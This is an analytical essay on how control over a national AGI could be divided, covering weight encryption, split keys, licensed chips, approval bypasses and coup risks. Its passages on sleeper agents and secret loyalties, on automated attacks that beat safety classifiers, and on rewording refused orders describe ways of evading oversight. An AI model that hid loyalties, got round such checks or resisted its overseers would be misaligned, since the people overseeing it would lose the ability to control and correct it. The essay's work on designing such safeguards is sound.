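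A national-security memorandum of June 5 applies both halves of the dilemma to the government's own systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command. A system that obeys only the chain of command would resist a rogue operator, but depending on how officials interpret the phrase, it might also leave no room for a supplier's restrictions.

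Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, and its voluntary commitments add outside inspection. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors can check how well a company guards its models, but the company keeps custody.

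### The arguments of 1948 and 2026

Several arguments from the custody dispute of 1948 are being made again. Michael's complaint about a supplier in the "operational decision chain" repeats the services' case for unity of command. The AEC's scientists said soldiers lacked the expertise to look after the bomb, and Amodei similarly said that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Training would do less to answer his argument than theirs, because the supplier makes a new model every few months. The two sides in 1948 also disagreed about whether the bomb was just another weapon. Hegseth's standard clause now treats AI as an ordinary purchase, while Anthropic holds that AI has advanced beyond some of the laws meant to restrain its use.

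Truman kept the bombs with the civilian AEC because a free society places civil authority above military power. In 2026 Trump and Hegseth made a democratic argument against the civilian custodian, Anthropic, by invoking elected authority. They had a point that Truman's opponents lacked, since Anthropic's executives were neither elected nor appointed by a president. Anthropic's best reply is that it claimed no authority over military decisions, only the right of any seller to refuse a sale.

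The AEC never claimed that right, and the law gave it no veto. Anthropic refused the president's terms, criticized them in public and sued, all of which would have been hard for a government agency. But the company proved weaker at delaying government orders. In 1961 the AEC delayed a presidential directive for more than three months by asking for a review, whereas Anthropic shut down two of its best models the day Lutnick's letter arrived.

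The AEC was also the only source of American bombs, while the Pentagon can choose among several AI suppliers. This helps satisfy the Always requirement, because the military can lose one supplier and still have a model. But it also makes any one company's refusal a weak safeguard. Suppose four suppliers could do a job and each would refuse it with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All four would refuse with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the Pentagon would find a willing supplier about three times in four. These numbers are invented, and real suppliers are not independent, because penalizing one warns the others. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. If the other companies heed that warning, the chance that all four refuse is much lower than 24%.

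## What could serve as a lock or a second key for an AGI?

Anthropic's usage policy could not block a Pentagon user who ignored it. Nuclear engineers dealt with a similar weakness by building a restriction, the permissive action link (PAL), into the weapon itself. Some restrictions can also be built into the computers that store and run an AI model, but no single device would do everything a PAL does. Someone could steal a model, run it without permission, secretly alter it or give it a harmful instruction, and these dangers require different controls.

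| Measure | What it protects | Who holds the key | Effect of losing keyholders or networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware | Possession | Whoever approves the hardware and signs the code | Running copies can continue, but starting new ones is hard |
| Approval by several people | Possession and modification | Designated staff | Changes and transfers wait |
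| A key split among several holders | Whatever the key unlocks | Any k of the n holders | The key works until fewer than k shares remain, then never again |
| Chips that need a renewed license | Operation | The licensing authority | The chips stop when the license expires |
| Tamper-evident logs | Instructions, but only after the fact | Whoever keeps the log, plus an outside witness | The model must stop or run with an incomplete record |

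### Encrypted weights and approved hardware

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly basic good practice. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

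Encryption begins at Level 1, but ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and in transit, and a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing, which RAND adds at Level 4, extends the protection to that moment. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip, and the key never leaves the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result with that key. Engineers call this attestation.
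3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If both are correct, the owner sends the weights, encrypted so that only a key generated inside the chip can open them.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs only code that the owner has signed, and releases only the model's answers.

A thief who copied the stored file could not read it. No employee holds the decryption key, so whoever can sign code for the chip holds much of the power. The signing key needs as much protection as the weights.

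The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written with help from security staff at AI companies, still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and chipmakers do not claim that it withstands physical attack. Closing the gaps takes years because it requires new chips. The draft's goal is to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates AI companies' defenses at roughly Level 3 in 2026, too low to stop a determined state.

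The closest equivalent to a PAL is a device that RAND proposes for Level 5. It would hold the weights in a tamperproof case and answer requests without ever outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing version.

A cruder lock takes advantage of the size of the weights. They may fill a terabyte or more, while a model's answers are short, so a data center can limit outgoing data to a rate that allows useful work but makes theft extremely slow. One of RAND's examples is a research server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take:

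10¹² bytes ÷ (4 × 10⁵ bytes per hour) = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years

RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data, but even that much would take more than 28 years. The margin is much smaller for a public service that answers millions of people. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a preliminary limit of this kind, which the company expected to tighten over time.

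These measures need not stop a model that is already running when the outside network fails, but they make it harder to move. Under the draft standard, any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, so a government could not quickly send its AGI out of a data center that was about to come under attack. It would need a second copy already in place elsewhere. RAND's Level 5 also ranks security well above availability and forbids any way of recovering a lost key, so whatever that key protects is lost forever. This strongly favors the Never requirement. A state that relied on an AGI for its defense could accept the ban on key recovery only if it kept several copies under different keys.

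Locking the weights also does not stop a rival from training a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that pace, the computing needed falls to an eighth in two years. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are harder to guard because they are also in documents, conversations and researchers' heads.

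### Why locked weights do not control instructions

A crew unlocks a nuclear weapon for a single use, but an AGI's weights have to be available inside the protected chips all day while people send it instructions. The hardware checks only that the code is approved and cannot check whether a request is lawful or wise. RAND acknowledges that even its tamperproof device would not prevent abuse of legitimate interfaces. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor, which let them use the model without stealing its weights.

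Controls on instructions have to work on every request. Since 2025 Anthropic has used separate AI models, called classifiers, to read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions. Unlike the tamperproof device, these filters are in daily use, but they are less dependable than a good lock. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic reported testing the filters with an automated attack system, which matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic built it to find weaknesses before others do, but a hostile state could presumably build one too.

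Logs make misuse harder to hide. In a common design, the computer records who gave each instruction, when, and what the model did. It then computes a fingerprint from the new entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. An outside institution that keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the alteration, even if the log's keeper made it. From Level 2 onward, RAND calls for logs that nobody can edit. At Level 4, the hardware has to prevent editing, for example with a link that carries data in only one direction.

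Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. It now attaches digital signatures to all text that passes between its models and its other internal systems, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier targets, explains that the aim is to protect against attackers who alter a model after training. Even a perfect log of officials' instructions is of limited use if someone has secretly replaced the model that answered them. By January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI that searches them for suspicious behavior by people or other models.

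A log of this kind can show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that every instruction was entered. It deters misuse only if someone independent reads it and can act on it. The company that made Claude Gov cannot see the model's monitoring records. The owner has to decide in advance what happens if the connection to the log fails. Stopping the model protects the record but leaves the state without its AGI. If the model keeps running and stores its entries locally, someone may destroy them before the connection returns.

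### Second approvals and split keys

Multi-party approval is the most mature of the five measures. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. RAND's Level 3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, and at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Level 4 adds a delay of about 24 hours to changes in the code that controls access to the weights, so that others can notice and block a malicious change.

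RAND borrows from nuclear practice. Level 4 calls for screening comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program for everyone with direct access to the weights, and at Level 5 nobody may work with the system alone. The companies had not gone this far in 2025. Anthropic did not claim that its protections that year would stop "sophisticated insiders", which included anyone able to request temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The second approval made a single stolen account harder to misuse, but Anthropic did not rely on it to stop a determined employee with access.

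Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves time, but it raises the question of whether Claude can count as the second person. The Air Force requires the second person to be able to promptly detect an incorrect act. Claude may be better at that than a tired engineer, but it would be a poor independent check on code another copy of Claude wrote, because both copies could miss the same mistake.

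If the approvers cannot be reached, the model keeps running but nobody can properly move or change it. The US standards agency NIST tells organizations to consider this risk where public safety may require an immediate response, in guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. During an attack on the network, an urgent repair might have to wait for a second approver or for the 24-hour delay to pass.

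In most approval systems, a program counts the approvals and then carries out the action, so everyone has to trust whoever runs the program. A split key reduces that dependence because the full key does not exist until enough holders combine their shares. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A trusted person draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each holder one point on it:

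(1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16)

Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder cannot work out the key. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and distributes five points. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which having fewer shares than required reveals nothing about the key.

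A key that decrypts the weights or signs new code might be split among company officers, government departments or courts. The mathematics for splitting a key has been known since the 1970s. Thiergart and colleagues recommend split keys as one way to enforce approval by two people, though their standard is still a draft. One remaining weakness is that a computer that reassembles the key briefly holds all of it. Newer methods avoid this by letting each holder contribute part of a signature.

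A split key can also fail permanently. An organization can replace an approver who dies, but if three of five shares are destroyed and there is no backup, nobody can recover the key. The earlier calculation gave a 3-of-5 rule about 99.9% availability on any one occasion, but it did not cover an attack that destroys several shares at once.

### Three approvals and one bypass

Suppose a national AGI has standing instructions that determine whose orders it follows and what it refuses to do. Five separate institutions each have one vote, and any change to the instructions needs three approvals. If each institution has an independent 1% chance of approving a wrongful change, the chance that such a change passes is about 0.001%, as in the earlier 3-of-5 example.

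Suppose that one administrator, who keeps the system running, can also change the instructions directly. The total risk then can't be lower than the risk from that administrator alone, however many approvals the rule requires. The same is true of a superior shared by several keyholders. The figures below assume that administrators act independently of the institutions and of each other.

| Arrangement | Chance of a wrongful change |
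|---|---|
| 3-of-5 rule with no bypass | about 0.001% |
| One administrator with a 1% chance of misuse | about 1.001% |
| One administrator with a 0.1% chance of misuse | about 0.101% |
| Three administrators who can each act alone, with a 1% chance each | about 3% |
| A bypass that needs two people, with a 1% chance each | about 0.011% |

An administrator who is exactly as trustworthy as each institution raises the risk a thousandfold, to that of a system with a single keyholder. Three such administrators make the system less secure than one with a single keyholder. An intruder who took over an administrator's account would have the same power, so the risk remains even if every administrator is loyal.

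The five institutions might never learn of the problem, because every change submitted to them would have the right approvals. They could be as confident as Robert McNamara was about the locks on Minuteman missiles.

RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass multi-party approval of security code. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bypassing the main security system as a separate category of attack. In 2025 Anthropic named "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, which implies that its controls had some.

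Bypasses often exist because of the Always requirement. If each of the five institutions is available 95% of the time, fewer than three are available about 0.12% of the time. An administrator who could bypass them, and who had the same availability, would reduce that to about 0.006%. The government would gain about a tenth of a percentage point of availability, but the risk of misuse would be a thousand times higher. On an ordinary day the gain is far too small to justify that risk, but a war could cut off all five institutions at once, and the administrator might then be the only person able to correct a malfunction.

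A narrower emergency route would be safer. It could require two people from different institutions, alert all the keyholders, and allow only a pause or a return to instructions the institutions had already approved. Anyone who abused this route could still do harm, for instance by pausing the AGI during an attack, but could not give the AGI new instructions.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

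The controls described so far work only if the model's owner wants them. Chips that need a license to run could restrain the owner too. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against developing AGI, proposes such chips. An authority it calls the "governor" would issue digitally signed licenses, each for a set number of hours or calculations. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and stop when the allowance ran out. If each license was small, the governor could turn off a model by withholding the next one. This would also stop a stolen model, but only if the thief ran it on chips that need a license.

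According to *Keep the Future Human*, the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version, and some manufacturers already lock and unlock features remotely. A basic version is therefore plausible, but the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in current AI chips suggest that the lock might not hold against a state with the chips in its own laboratories. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says a national project should explore hardware controls, mainly for verifying international agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more modest feature, software that lets a chip report its location, as technically manageable. As a way to control a national AGI, licensing is the least mature of the five measures.

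The length of the license sets the balance between Always and Never. If each license lasts L days and the network fails at a random moment, the chips keep running for L/2 days on average. If the governor decides to stop a misused model, it may have to wait up to L days for the license to expire. With one-hour licenses, the governor can stop a misused model within the hour, but a network failure lasting more than an hour also stops every legitimate model. With 30-day licenses, the chips would keep running for an average of 15 days without contact, but a rogue operator could keep using them for up to a month.

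A government could also keep a supply of future licenses in a safe at the data center. That would be a form of pre-delegation, and the government would likewise have to trust whoever could open the safe.

A governor could also use the power to withhold a license to coerce others. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models by sending the company a letter, and it needed the company to comply. With licensed chips, a governor could cut off even an ally that had its own data center and copy of the weights. The threat alone might be enough, because an ally whose hospitals, tax system and network defenses depended on the AGI would have to consider the governor's wishes in any serious dispute. Pakistan had a similar fear about American locks, but someone would have had to act to disable its arsenal, whereas licensed chips would stop working unless the governor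 kept renewing their licenses.

The same threat could work inside a country. A head of government who controlled the licenses could shut down systems used by a court, a regional government or a critical newspaper. A chipmaker that controlled them could pressure the government. Better security would not help, because the harder a license is to evade, the more power it gives to whoever issues it. The licensing service would also be an obvious target in a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to consider sabotaging each other's AI projects, and one successful attack on the service could stop every chip that depended on it.

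Longer licenses would weaken the threat by giving the user time to negotiate or find other chips, but they would make the off switch slower. Splitting the power to issue licenses would keep any one official from using them as a weapon. If any k of n institutions can renew a license, it takes n − k + 1 of them to block the renewal. Under a 3-of-5 rule, someone who wanted to shut down the AGI would have to win over or disable three institutions. If all five had to agree to each renewal, any one of them could shut down the AGI.

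## Who should direct a national AGI, and who should be able to refuse?

Split keys and renewable licenses can divide power over an AGI, but someone still has to choose the keyholders and decide which actions need their consent. Proposals from 2024 and 2025 differ on these choices, largely because their authors fear different people.

### A chain of command under the government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, mainly feared company executives and foreign spies. In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture with the leading companies. He compared letting a chief executive control superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. An executive might gain the power to overthrow the government, and unvetted employees might misuse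 the system unnoticed. He thought only the government could supply "a sane chain of command".

He trusts the government because its restraints are old. The US military could already seize power or kill nearly every American civilian, but laws, courts, shared norms and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for a very long time. The country doesn't rely on private companies with rival arsenals to restrain its nuclear forces. AI companies' own special governance structures, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

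Aschenbrenner also argued that ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI systems improve themselves. In a single week, leaders might get unclear safety results and learn that a rival has stolen the weights. He compared this to fighting a war, and he wasn't confident that even a government project would cope.

These are good arguments against leaving the decision to one executive, but they don't settle who within the government should make it. Someone must have final authority, and in the American nuclear chain of command that is the president alone. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to take part by providing funding and checks and balances, but left the details for later.

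### A board that can stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse starts with an existing government AGI project and proposes a board to stop it from building something its staff can't control. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five experts, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from the same party. That board can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, whereas Congress would pass a statute giving the AGI board binding power to say no.

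Technical teams would have to bring the board a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would need one before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. A supermajority would have to approve each step. If that meant four votes out of five, any two members could block a step. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this would probably cause long pauses, because nobody knew in 2025 how to make a complete safety case for a much more advanced model.

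Stopping a training run would be far easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate him. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The president could also order a halt through the same colleague. A remote switch wouldn't work, because the data center would have no connection to outside networks.

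Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt the system. Suppose 200 people have this power, and on any given day each has a 0.1% chance of calling a mistaken or malicious halt. The chance of at least one such halt is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18% a day. A training project could tolerate an hour's interruption every five or six days. But if an AGI were already defending the country's networks, an enemy could switch off the defense for an hour by recruiting just one of the 200. A rule that lets any of them stop the system therefore suits development much better than operation.

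Staff with less urgent concerns would get a dissent channel, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would hear the case and try to resolve it. Dissenters could appeal, and those who wanted to stay anonymous could have a surrogate speak for them. A similar channel could have helped Major Harold Hering, whose question about the president's sanity ended his Air Force career.

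The board would judge only technical safety. Other officials would decide how to use the AGI against foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope, though an internal coup is on the list of crises to plan for. A president could therefore turn a safe AGI against his opponents without asking the board. If he needed to connect it to new systems, the board would vote only on whether the connection was safe.

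### When a leader no longer needs followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI better than top human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design could let one person or a small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy. The likeliest culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The other two proposals mostly leave this danger aside.

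Every ruler so far has depended on people who can refuse, delay or leak. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out and civil servants to run the country afterward. AI that replaces them could be loyal to one person, and this could happen without a plot. Forethought imagines a military that buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. The flaw might go unnoticed until the two conflict.

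This undercuts Aschenbrenner's best argument, which relied on generals refusing illegal orders. An AGI might do much of the work that now gives generals and their staffs the chance to refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each with an independent 80% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient AI does eight of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. If it does all ten, the order always succeeds. The numbers are invented, but they show why a country could lose this protection without changing its laws.

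Nuclear command and control has the same weakness. Its locks, codes and two-person crews guard against disobedient subordinates, and only the people between the president and the weapons guard against the president. A nuclear strike is also of little use to a president who wants to stay in office, while an AGI that can watch opponents, write propaganda and direct police robots would be very useful. The nuclear chain of command has therefore never had to withstand a president's temptation to use the weapons to keep power, but a government that copied it for AGI would need it to withstand that temptation.

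AI could also have a secret loyalty. A company's chief executive might replace his engineers with AI that obeyed him and tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on until one of them ended up in the military. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very hard to slip such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but expected it to get easier as AI took over the work of building AI.

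The last danger is exclusive access. A leader who is the only person with an AGI that has superhuman skill at strategy or hacking doesn't need robots loyal to him, because he could use it to hack other people's. He could also ask the AGI how to get more systems loyal to him adopted, so the dangers reinforce each other.

### Forethought's remedies and their limits

Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and companies to write that refusal into their training rules and government contracts. It also wants outside auditors to have access to the training data and code so they can check the systems for secret loyalties. Security measures should restrict even a company's most senior executives, who might otherwise demand a version of the model without safeguards.

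For military AI, Forethought suggests two ways to keep one person from controlling too much force. A general could command large numbers of autonomous weapons only through human officers who each controlled a few. Alternatively, several people would have to approve orders to a large group of weapons, with more approvals needed for bigger changes of objective. Perhaps a court could also veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, AI weapons might be designed never to fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a human rebellion. The weapons should also have an off switch that works even if the AI disobeys.

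One objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove all these safeguards first. Forethought answers that removing safeguards takes effort and alarms other powerful people, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when little stands in their way. That is plausible, but later events weakened one of its examples, contract terms, which it counted on because a government can't change them unilaterally. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its terms and labeled the company a security risk when it refused.

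Another remedy is to buy from several suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 2% chance of delivering AI with a secret loyalty, using three suppliers instead of one cuts the chance that all the systems are compromised from 2% to 0.0008%, but raises the chance that at least one is compromised to almost 6%. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when nobody else could intervene. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised one and somebody is willing to order them to.

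With a single national project, rivals could no longer check its models, the project's own AI might have to do the auditing, and every ministry would depend on the same system. Forethought would therefore avoid centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, such as theft by a foreign state or a reckless race. Aschenbrenner thought those dangers made it necessary. The disagreement is about whether foreign theft or a domestic seizure of power is more likely, and neither side has a good way to estimate that.

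### The case for a second consent, and its price

The simplest safeguard against a dangerous leader is to require somebody else's agreement. As with a nuclear first strike, this works best if the president can't dismiss that person, which is true of both legislators and judges. A judge can say whether an order is lawful, but usually has to rely on the facts the government provides. A legislator can object that a lawful order is foolish or cruel, but can also hold it up to extract a favor.

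Shared access works differently, because it requires nobody's permission. If legislators from every party, outside auditors and the project's own staff can use the same strategic AI as the president, he has less of an advantage and they are more likely to recognize what he is doing. Forethought proposes sharing strategic abilities widely, giving hacking abilities first to those defending critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee the use of AI to develop weapons. But each extra user might leak or misuse the system, so sharing access somewhat increases the risk from people other than the president.

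Opponents of vetoes have two strong arguments. The first is that vetoes slow decisions, and the case for the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons also rests on the need for speed. The second is that vetoes weaken accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses an AGI badly, but if five officials must agree, each can blame the others, and a judge who wrongly blocked an urgent operation would probably keep his job.

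The argument from speed is weaker than it first appears. Aschenbrenner's own example of a hard wartime choice is whether to delay a training run by three months, a decision that leaves time to consult a judge. Decisions are urgent mostly during an attack, and a government can authorize much of its defense in advance. No one needs to spy on the political opposition or change an AGI's loyalties within minutes. The argument from accountability is harder to answer, although a president who used the AGI to cancel the next election would not be accountable to voters either.

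### Should the AI itself refuse?

If AI takes over the work of people who could have refused, perhaps it should also take over the duty to refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give AI agents any power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone tells them to break it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a longer article, warns that agents without this restraint could severely threaten life, liberty and the rule of law.

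The idea borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that a human agent has an independent duty to follow the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from crimes that subordinates committed under instructions. An AI agent would likewise refuse to act illegally, even if doing so would benefit the person giving the order.

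However, lawmakers wrote most laws for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that something harmless when one person does it may be harmful when an AI does it much faster or on a vast scale. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei made a similar point about surveillance. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it is unclear what intent means for a machine. By May 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still described law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable".

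The worst problem for a national AGI is a dispute about what the law is. Suppose a president declares an emergency, his lawyers say it lets him detain legislators, and no court has ruled. If the AGI accepts the lawyers' opinion, it is no check on him, but if it decides for itself, it acts as a constitutional judge nobody appointed. As a middle course, it could refuse orders that clearly violate a statute or a court ruling, and delay carrying out disputed orders against domestic opponents until a court decides. That would stop crude abuses but not lawful ones, which an officer's duty to refuse illegal orders doesn't stop either.

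AI refusal also fails differently from human refusal. Suppose an AGI refuses 90% of unlawful orders and all its copies decide alike. An order then has a 10% chance of succeeding, about the same as with the ten officials. But if the leader can reword the order 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A general who received the same illegal order 20 times would have told someone. Forethought therefore wants AI to alert independent people when anyone asks for help with a coup. These alerts may matter more than raising the refusal rate by another percentage point.

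### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, including whose instructions come first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from October of that year, had five levels:

1. Root rules, which only OpenAI writes and nobody else can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or kinds of user.
3. Instructions from developers who build applications on the model.
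4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override.

Root rules were mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking laws. If two of them conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. This is sensible for a chatbot but questionable for a system defending a country. An enemy who could create such a conflict could make the AGI "fail impotent", Feaver's phrase about a disabled arsenal.

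On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

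Under the revised Spec, the model should warn people about consequences they have overlooked, without treating its guess about what they would eventually want as their decision. It must also support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and report any disagreement. It may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. A model that followed the Spec would be like an officer who openly objects to a bad order, obeys if the order is within the rules, and never mutinies. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

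Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. Outsiders can more easily test whether a model follows rules than whether it has good character, because they know in advance what counts as breaking a rule. A model with good character might respond better to an order that no rule-writer foresaw, but a general would find it harder to predict which orders it would refuse.

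In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether to give machines far more power. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Dario Amodei called the suggestion that he favored surrendering human free will "absurd". He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

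Amodei's distinction is useful, but a right to refuse doesn't fit neatly into either half of it. An AGI that won't help a president spy on his opponents is only declining a task, yet its refusal may determine who governs. The risk is smaller if the AGI can only decline, because people can still do the job themselves or shut it down. Allowing it to actively resist is much riskier, because it would need the power to overrule a government and might one day use that power by mistake.

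### Who writes the refusal rules?

An AGI that declines orders but accepts correction has a weakness, because a leader who can retrain it can remove the refusal. Whoever writes its most basic rules also has more authority over it than the president. If the government were an ordinary customer under OpenAI's order of authority, OpenAI would hold that position. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favors AI whose benefits and control are not "concentrated in the hands of a few", yet OpenAI alone writes the root rules. The Pentagon raised much the same objection to Anthropic's restrictions.

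If the president wrote the refusal rules, unelected executives would no longer control them, but he could define every order of his own as lawful, which would be worse. A legislature has a better claim to write them. It could pass the main rules as a statute, leave disputed meanings to the courts, and require a delay before any change took effect. But legislators would be slow to fix a bad rule and might write vague ones. Vague rules would leave much of the real power with the engineers who turned the statute into training data.

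Publishing the rules would help limit that power. Forethought wants developers to share the full rules for high-stakes systems with several overseers and to publish at least a redacted version. If a refusal rule is secret, nobody outside the project can tell whether it protects the public or exempts one person from every other rule. More readers might also catch an honest mistake, like the one in the secret nuclear orders that President Johnson corrected in 1968.

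### A scheme with three tiers

These ideas can be combined so that the amount of consent required depends on what someone wants the AGI to do. In the hypothetical scheme below, standing authority means permission given in advance for a class of tasks.

| Tasks | Who has to agree | If they can't be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, such as translation, logistics and defense of the government's own networks | Nobody beyond the standing authority, but the AGI logs everything | Work continues |
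| Sensitive work, such as attacks on foreign networks or research on dangerous weapons | Two officials, one from outside the requester's chain of command | Designated alternates decide, or the task waits |
| Domestic force or surveillance, and any change to the AGI's loyalties or refusal rules | The president, a legislator from each main party, and a judge | The AGI keeps its last approved rules |

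Standing authority resembles nuclear pre-delegation, so it needs similar limits. It should cover only reversible actions, such as isolating an infected computer, and it should expire unless the legislature renews it.

Suppose an enemy attacks the country's networks at night and cuts off the capital. The AGI keeps defending government systems, which is routine and needs no new approval. Striking back at the enemy's computers requires approval from two posts. With one person in each post, and the earlier figures of 95% availability and a 1% risk of misuse per person, both are available 90.25% of the time and the risk that they misuse the system together is 0.01%. If any of three people can fill each post, availability rises above 99.9% and the risk of misuse rises to about 0.09%. The added availability is probably worth the added risk, provided the alternates work in different places so that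 one attack doesn't cut them all off.

The scheme's drawback here is that the AGI would have to keep absorbing damage if only a counterattack could stop it and every approver was out of reach. The government could accept that damage, or authorize a narrow counterattack in advance and accept the risk of hitting an innocent hospital's computers. The government would still have its human forces, including its nuclear ones, which the scheme doesn't affect. And because nobody could change the AGI's loyalties during the attack, an enemy couldn't get them changed by faking an emergency.

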